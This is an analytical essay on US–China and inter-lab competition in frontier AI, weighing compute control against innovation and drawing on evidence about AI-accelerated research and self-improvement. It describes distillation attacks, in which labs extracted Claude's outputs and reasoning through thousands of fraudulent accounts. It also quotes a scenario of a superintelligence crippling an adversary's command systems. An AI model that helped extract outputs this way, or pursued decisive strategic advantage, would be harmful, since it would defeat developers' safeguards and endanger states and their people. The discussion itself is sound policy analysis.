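# Frontier AI competition: a race for innovation or a struggle for infrastructure and strategic control

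## The two accounts and the terms they use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build these models, and the US and Chinese governments treat the result as a matter of national power. Some analysts think new ideas and the speed of discovery mainly decide who leads (the innovation account). Others think the lead depends mainly on control of scarce physical and financial inputs, namely chips, data centres, electricity, data and money (the control account).

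Two statements sit near opposite ends of the argument. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the banner "Winning the Race", begins by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. In the epigraph, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative and American innovation the means to achieve it. In *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (August 2026), Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, argues instead that the United States will stay dominant for as long as it controls the infrastructure underneath the models, however good the Chinese models get.

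The White House draws on both accounts. The web page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under infrastructure, it ties the "path to AI dominance" to ending a stagnation in American energy capacity that dates from the 1970s. Under diplomacy and security, it includes stronger enforcement of export controls on computing hardware. A rich government can pursue both approaches for a while, but the choice matters when they call for different policies, as when Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote that remark and the Plan's opening lines to dispute them. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, also doubt that "race" is the right word.

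### How developers make and run a frontier model

A model starts as a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data, human ratings, and tasks such as mathematics and coding where software can check the answer. It needs less compute than pre-training but much more labour, although artificially generated data is reducing that need.

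"Compute" here means the capacity used to train, test and run models, made up of chips, data centres and power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows that the biggest single run now draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

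The final run is nonetheless a minor part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with total research and development compute spending at three companies for which they could estimate both. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including 9.6% on the final runs of models it released. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, the final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

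Experiments matter to the dispute because they require both ideas and compute. A researcher with a promising method needs chips to find out whether it works at scale, so compute is partly an input to ideas. But Denain and Wu also point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer from others can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. One way to learn it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

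Running the finished model for users, which developers call inference, uses compute with every request. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, use much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and half inference. Anthropic leans further towards research, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion to training, research and its own use of its models. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and reports that customers want more than it can supply, so the chips it uses to serve them are unavailable to its researchers.

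### The AI stack

In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang (2026), then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, divides the AI industry into five layers, each of which depends on the one beneath. Energy is at the bottom, and Huang calls it the binding constraint on how much AI the world can run. The second layer is chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, with fast memory and fast links between them. The third is data centres, which provide the land, power delivery, cooling and networking that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine. Models are the fourth layer, and at the top are the applications that customers pay for, such as coding assistants or self-driving cars.

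Applications and the layers below them do depend on each other, though Huang's company sold chips, and it suits a chip seller to say that every application increases demand for every layer below it. Huang's example is DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 with open weights, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Huang says the free model raised demand for chips and energy because more people started building on it.

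The layers differ in how many firms can supply them. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. The control account depends on chokepoints existing and lasting. Huang's scheme does not include data and money as layers, but the control account counts them among the scarce inputs because developers need both before they can use any of the layers.

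### Who competes

Epoch AI tracks five American companies competing at the frontier: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It measures their compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work. Its median estimates for December 2025 range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind so close behind that it may have more than OpenAI. The best-known Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), MiniMax and Tencent. Some of them work on a far smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

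Most of these companies also do business with their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its model Claude, and compete with it.

The other contest is between the United States and China. A 2017 Chinese government plan, summarised in JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), called for catching up with the leading nations by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025, and becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute.

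Those two numbers are consistent with both accounts, though they seem to favor the control account. Wang adds that American labs earn more, that the revenue pays for talented engineers, many of them Chinese, and that these engineers also come for the compute. American labs therefore have more chips, more money and more talent, and a single snapshot cannot show which of the three explains their performance.

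### The claims, stated exactly

A piece of arithmetic helps here. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Multiply a developer's physical training compute, C, by the efficiency of its methods, A, and the product is its effective compute, E. For two developers,

E₁ / E₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂).

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute matches that rival if its methods are ten times as efficient. The innovation account is the claim that, among developers with enough compute to take part, differences in A explain most of who leads. The control account is the claim that differences in C explain most of it, and that whoever holds the inputs behind C can keep them from others. The second part of the control account could be false even if the first is true, because compute could determine who leads and still be for sale to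 anyone.

Epoch AI lists three ways a lab with less compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention can put it ahead. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than its rivals, since a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap at tenfold. When ideas spread quickly, A₁ / A₂ moves towards one, which removes any lead based on better ideas and leaves the ratio of compute. Someone who believes that AI methods leak quickly therefore has a reason to doubt that innovation gives anyone a lasting lead, which may bring them closer to the control account.

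The formula is a simplification, because labs use some of their C to run the experiments that improve A. An idea that a lab found only because it had enough compute for a thousand trial runs fits both accounts, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit.

People in the industry also disagree about this, even within China. Chip.pl's *Szanse Chin na wyprzedzenie USA w wyścigu o AI są małe* (January 2026) reported that Lin Junyang, technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave China less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. The article treats the gap in compute as possibly decisive. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought the world's leading AI company could well be Chinese within the same period, and pointed to China's record of scaling up technologies such as electric cars.

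### Speed, rank and power

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together questions that can have different answers.

The causes of progress across the field may differ from the causes of one lab's lead over another. A new method that every lab adopts within months could speed up the whole field without changing the labs' order. Growth in compute could also drive most of the progress while differences in research skill determine which of several equally equipped labs comes first. Evidence that compute or ideas have driven progress is therefore not enough to show that they determine which lab leads.

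Views differ on how a lead in AI becomes power. Some expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over every rival. In the view of JPMorganChase's analysts, the American government is betting that the most capable models will bring strategic advantage, while the Chinese government is betting that wide adoption, scale and use in physical industry will count for more. The Plan's opening lines blur this distinction. They begin with a race for dominance and end by treating the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" as the winner, though the country with the best model may not have the most users.

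### What each account predicts

The two accounts compete over rank, and there they lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If ideas decide | If control decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in rank | They happen without matching changes in compute | They follow changes in compute |
| Denying a rival chips | The gap between leader and rival hardly moves | The gap widens |
| A lab with far less compute | It can take the lead with a better method | It can get close but not pass |
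| A breakthrough that everyone copies | The order depends on who finds the next one | The order goes back to that of compute |

"Compute" should mean the compute a lab uses for frontier work, which can differ greatly from what its parent company owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that Google DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's share. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, and used much of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

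Under the control account, a poorer rival can still reach the level of today's models, but it remains behind the leader, and the delay grows if the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's grows. If training runs grow fivefold a year on both sides, a rival whose runs are always a tenth the size of the leader's reaches any given size about 17 months after the leader. Better methods shared by both would shorten the wait.

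Denying chips to Chinese labs is a fair test of the account only if the labs actually lose access to them. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, so if the gap doesn't change under controls that can be evaded, that is at least as much evidence against the controls as against the account. Chips already delivered also keep working for years, which delays any effect.

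The hardest problem is that a better model can lead to more compute, because it brings in customers whose money buys chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, its compute bill nearly quadrupled, and its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in six months. After this loop has run for a while, rankings of labs by capability and by compute would tend to match under either account. Telling the accounts apart requires knowing whether capability or compute rose first, and allowing for Anthropic having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it.

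## Whether AI competition has a finish line

Whether ideas or chips decide who leads in frontier AI, the value of that lead depends largely on whether the competition is a race. A race has an end point, a prize for whoever gets there first, and rivals who want that prize. The contest to put people on the Moon had all three, but most contests between countries or companies don't.

| Contest | End point | Prize for coming first | Do the rivals want the same prize? |
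|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | A crewed landing on the Moon | Prestige, which the second to land mostly misses | Yes |
| Arms race | None, unless one side disables the other | A military edge until the rival copies it | Yes: superiority, or at least safety |
| Commercial rivalry | None | Profit until rivals catch up, and for longer where customers can't easily leave | Often, but they can share a market |

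Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, argue that AI competition is partly an arms race and partly a market, and that neither has a finish line. Historically, weapons research has given one country a temporary advantage, until others copied its work. To win permanently, the leader would have to use that advantage to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. In a market, a first mover can keep its customers if its product has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI, because users switch between models for cost and convenience. They acknowledge that companies might still find lasting advantages, such as lower prices or faster responses.

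### The argument for a finish line

People who expect a finish line usually have in mind a threshold in AI research, after which nobody can catch the leader. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up compounds, since better AI makes the research faster again.
3. Whoever is in front therefore pulls further ahead.
4. The gap eventually becomes a decisive strategic advantage.

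AI helping to build its own successors is usually called recursive self-improvement. The steps in the argument are worth testing separately, because someone can accept the first two and reject the rest.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

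The published case centres on an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

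Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, which it attributed to reasoning models, a new method that doesn't require automating research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These figures came from interviews and informal polls, and METR found them hard to interpret.

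Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments still take chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI helped as much as making every employee four times faster at everything, AI progress would go about 1.75 times faster. METR's numbers can be roughly checked against this estimate. If AI supplies four fifths of a doubling, it has raised the pace about 1.8 times, which on Redwood's conversion means AI is worth slightly more than a fourfold speed-up of the entire staff. The Redwood paper, which discussed an earlier model, considered a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. So either the models have improved a great deal since then, or Redwood's conversion is too pessimistic, or METR credits AI with too much. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output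 of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and noted that some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI progress. The company meets it when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling of the pace that the company either observes or expects. But the announcement is a forecast, and Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration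 it expected, or when. One day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Current evidence puts Anthropic's models close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had already crossed it in July. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

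Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which it published in October. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose 30% faster after April 1 (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before), but the difference was not statistically significant. People still had to correct about 88% of code changes, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

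A 30% increase is also about the lowest figure METR considered likely for Anthropic. Google had only about six months of data after April 1, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. Google's executives have made much more confident claims than its report does. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at a round table about Argon that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, but the article gives no new measurement to go with the remark. AI can help with every new model without changing the overall pace much, so the first step looks probable at Anthropic and unproved at Google.

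### Whether the leader pulls away

The second and third steps are easier to judge with a small model. Take A, the efficiency of a lab's methods, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = k·A^r,

where k is a positive constant and r measures how strongly better AI feeds back into research. A rival follows exactly the same path, L months later. What happens to the ratio between them depends on r:

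- If r is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards one, even though both labs keep improving.
- If r equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^(kL).
- If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and the ratio keeps rising until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

Arbel and Tokson write that a durable advantage requires exponential growth, and they doubt that self-improvement will deliver it. In the model, exponential growth only preserves the leader's relative advantage, so a finish line requires even faster growth. But the model also weakens their claim that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves, because a rival that starts six months late stays six months late in all three cases. If r is above 1, the leader's advantage from those six months keeps growing. Someone who believes in a finish line can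 therefore accept that every rival will eventually reach today's level and still expect the leader to be out of reach. A rival can catch up only if the leader hits a limit or the rival learns from the leader.

METR's doubling doesn't show which case applies. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stayed there, a lab six months behind would now be as far behind in capability as a lab a year behind used to be. The gap would be bigger, but it wouldn't be compounding. METR saw no sign that methods, data, training compute or compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make very significant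 contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might happen soon.

Arbel and Tokson expect limits because diminishing returns are normal in technology. They think the final bottlenecks will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. If they are right, compounding may get a lab to the point where these inputs run short, and the control account would explain who leads after that.

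Their other objection is that AI methods spread through papers, hired researchers and copied outputs, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Dan Wang's more recent estimate is larger, at six to nine months, but neither figure suggests that the United States has been widening its lead for years.

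Anthropic evidently takes leaks seriously. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Secrecy may also work better than it used to. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are internal and unreleased. Rivals can't train on the outputs of these models without breaking in, and comparisons between released models don't include them. If labs increasingly keep their best models for their own research, past rates of catching up will be a poor guide to future ones.

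### From a lead to dominance

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes a letter in which Wang traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang writes that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might provide such an advantage by crippling an adversary's command systems with cyberattacks or by improving itself until its owner had an insurmountable scientific lead. Wang doubts that either advantage would last, because Chinese labs are close enough to follow. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, Wang argues, the United States may lose its monopoly on the technology as it did with the atomic bomb.

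Both sides can use the atomic bomb as a comparison. Roggeveen argues that the race to build it mattered during the Second World War, which would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. Coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to disable the Soviet Union. The value of building the bomb first therefore depended on whether the rivals were already at war, as well as on how powerful the weapon was.

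The countries in question now have nuclear weapons too. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with cyber operations or AI-directed attacks. A threatened country might also strike before the leader was ready. Still, nobody can say what a much more capable AI could do, and if research compounds quickly enough, a lead of months could be worth decades of ordinary military research. But the leader would have to turn that research into working equipment, find nearly all of its rival's weapons, and be confident enough of success to try. METR's evidence concerns the pace of software research, not whether a leader could do these things. The last of the four steps has the least evidence.

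In *The Myth of the AI Race*, the political scientist Colin Kahl (2026) objects that AI competition spans four areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep their lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines. He also expected President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to make a divided outcome more likely.

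Kahl's argument is strong if models are one field among several. Under the finish-line argument, models improve all the other fields, because an AI that was good enough at research could also design better chips and robots. In that case, a lead in models would spread to the other fields as fast as factories could be built or converted.

### Whether the rivals want the same prize

The American labs mostly have the same goal. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes them as racing one another to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it throughout the economy.

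Chinese policy documents support his view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI at scale.

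Published plans are limited evidence, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have talked about pursuing AGI. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories might also change its mind if it saw an American lead turning into a military threat. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, thinks the idea of a race is more deeply embedded in China, where it reflects a political and economic imperative. He thinks American politicians use it more to justify policies after the fact.

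U.S. officials also disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer, the Biden administration grew increasingly worried that China might reach AGI first, and so wanted to limit its access to chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Sacks's goal gives the United States a reason to sell chips to China rather than withhold them.

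### Who promoted the race story

Companies that stood to benefit have promoted the idea of an AI race in Washington since at least 2017, the year China published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

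Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

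Other promoters wanted less regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data.

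The story has also supported opposite policies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, has called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's idea of winning suits its business. That is a good reason to distrust the slogan, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the contracts or the policies, and Transformer accepts that some promoters sincerely believe what they say. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research organisations that helped shape Biden's approach.

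People who don't sell chips or models also think the rivalry is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, set out what they think America needs to win the "innovation race". Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any other competitive industry.

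The companies' behaviour supports this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, in the same weeks that METR was documenting his company's doubled pace. Arbel and Tokson would add that belief in a race can help create one, because each country treats the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent. If so, the lobbyists' talk of a race may have made the competition more like one.

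## The innovation account: new ideas set the pace and then spread

People who hold the innovation account argue roughly as follows:

1. What AI models can do depends mainly on discoveries, such as new network designs and training methods.
2. Discoveries come from talented people who are free to experiment and have rivals to beat.
3. Whoever makes discoveries faster therefore leads.

The conclusion also requires discoveries to stay with the lab that made them long enough to matter, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

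Supporters of the innovation account draw several policies from it. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, in July 2026, David Sacks said the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Others want open research, so that more people can find improvements. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg gave this as one reason for releasing Meta's models openly, though Epoch AI notes that Meta has since backed away from the policy. The account also favors welcoming foreign researchers. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that higher pay is part of the reason. If the United States drove them out, its main rival would gain their talent.

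Economists have studied other industries to test the claim about rivalry. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared the patents of British firms with the amount of competition in their industries. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, but where competition is fierce, a firm that has fallen behind can expect little profit from catching up. More competition in frontier AI could either increase or reduce innovation.

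There is reasonable evidence that new ideas affect how fast the whole field advances. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later. Labs were also using more and more compute throughout, so separating the effect of new ideas from that of compute requires statistical estimates of algorithmic progress.

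### The transformer

In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that compares every word in a passage with every other word at once. Earlier designs mostly read text one word after another, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Anyone could build on the paper, and OpenAI began its GPT series in 2018 (the T stands for transformer). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to catch up with a product based on the design its own researchers had published.

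The transformer probably did more than any other single idea to speed up the field, but it gave Google no lasting lead. Using an idea well seems to have mattered more than having it first. Epoch AI says the transformer's efficiency advantage over older designs grows with the amount of training compute. Labs with the most chips therefore gain the most from it, so an idea available to everyone can still widen the gap between rich and poor labs.

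### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company hid the model's raw reasoning and published little about its training. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a paper describing its methods. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4.3 months, and Raschka (2026) counts 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* DeepSeek also seems to have needed much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many.

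Secrecy didn't stop the idea from spreading, partly because every other lab knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one person had done it. According to hearsay reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement. Similarly, in biology, academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Their version scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for the original.

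R1 had a large effect on the industry. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's store, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20%, and many Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models. It is less clear whether R1 had caught up with closed models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, even after 11 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, writing that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's report that Chinese companies rushed to put it into their products.

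Even with those reservations, the case poses a problem for the innovation account. OpenAI's discovery changed how every frontier lab trains its models, but OpenAI's lead on many tests lasted only months. An idea can therefore set the pace for the whole field without giving its discoverer a lasting lead. A supporter can reply that a few months are enough if the discoverer uses them to win customers and buy chips, or makes the next discovery before rivals have absorbed the last one. In the first possibility, money and hardware sustain the lead, which brings in the control account. The second requires one lab to keep making discoveries first, which is hard because labs recruit from one another and read the same papers.

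### How distillation works

Rivals can also learn directly from a model's answers, which is faster than working out how its developer trained it. A typical distillation project goes like this:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as writing code, and prepares thousands of tasks that need it.
2. It sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), ideally asking for the reasoning as well as the answer.
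3. It checks the replies and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model (the student) to give the remaining replies to the same tasks.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a small example of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024 researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

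In the original meaning of the term, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. An outsider normally sees only the finished text and gets less information from each reply. The text can still teach a great deal. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, some 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to distil R1 into smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, with these results:

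| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

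The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses nearly all of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. Distillation thus transfers some skills much more cheaply than others. It also depended here on the pre-training of the Qwen models, which Alibaba had already paid for.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

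In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

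Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic is an interested party, and it argues that its findings strengthen the case for export controls because the Chinese labs' progress depends partly on American models and distillation on this scale needs advanced chips.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claim that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading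 because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

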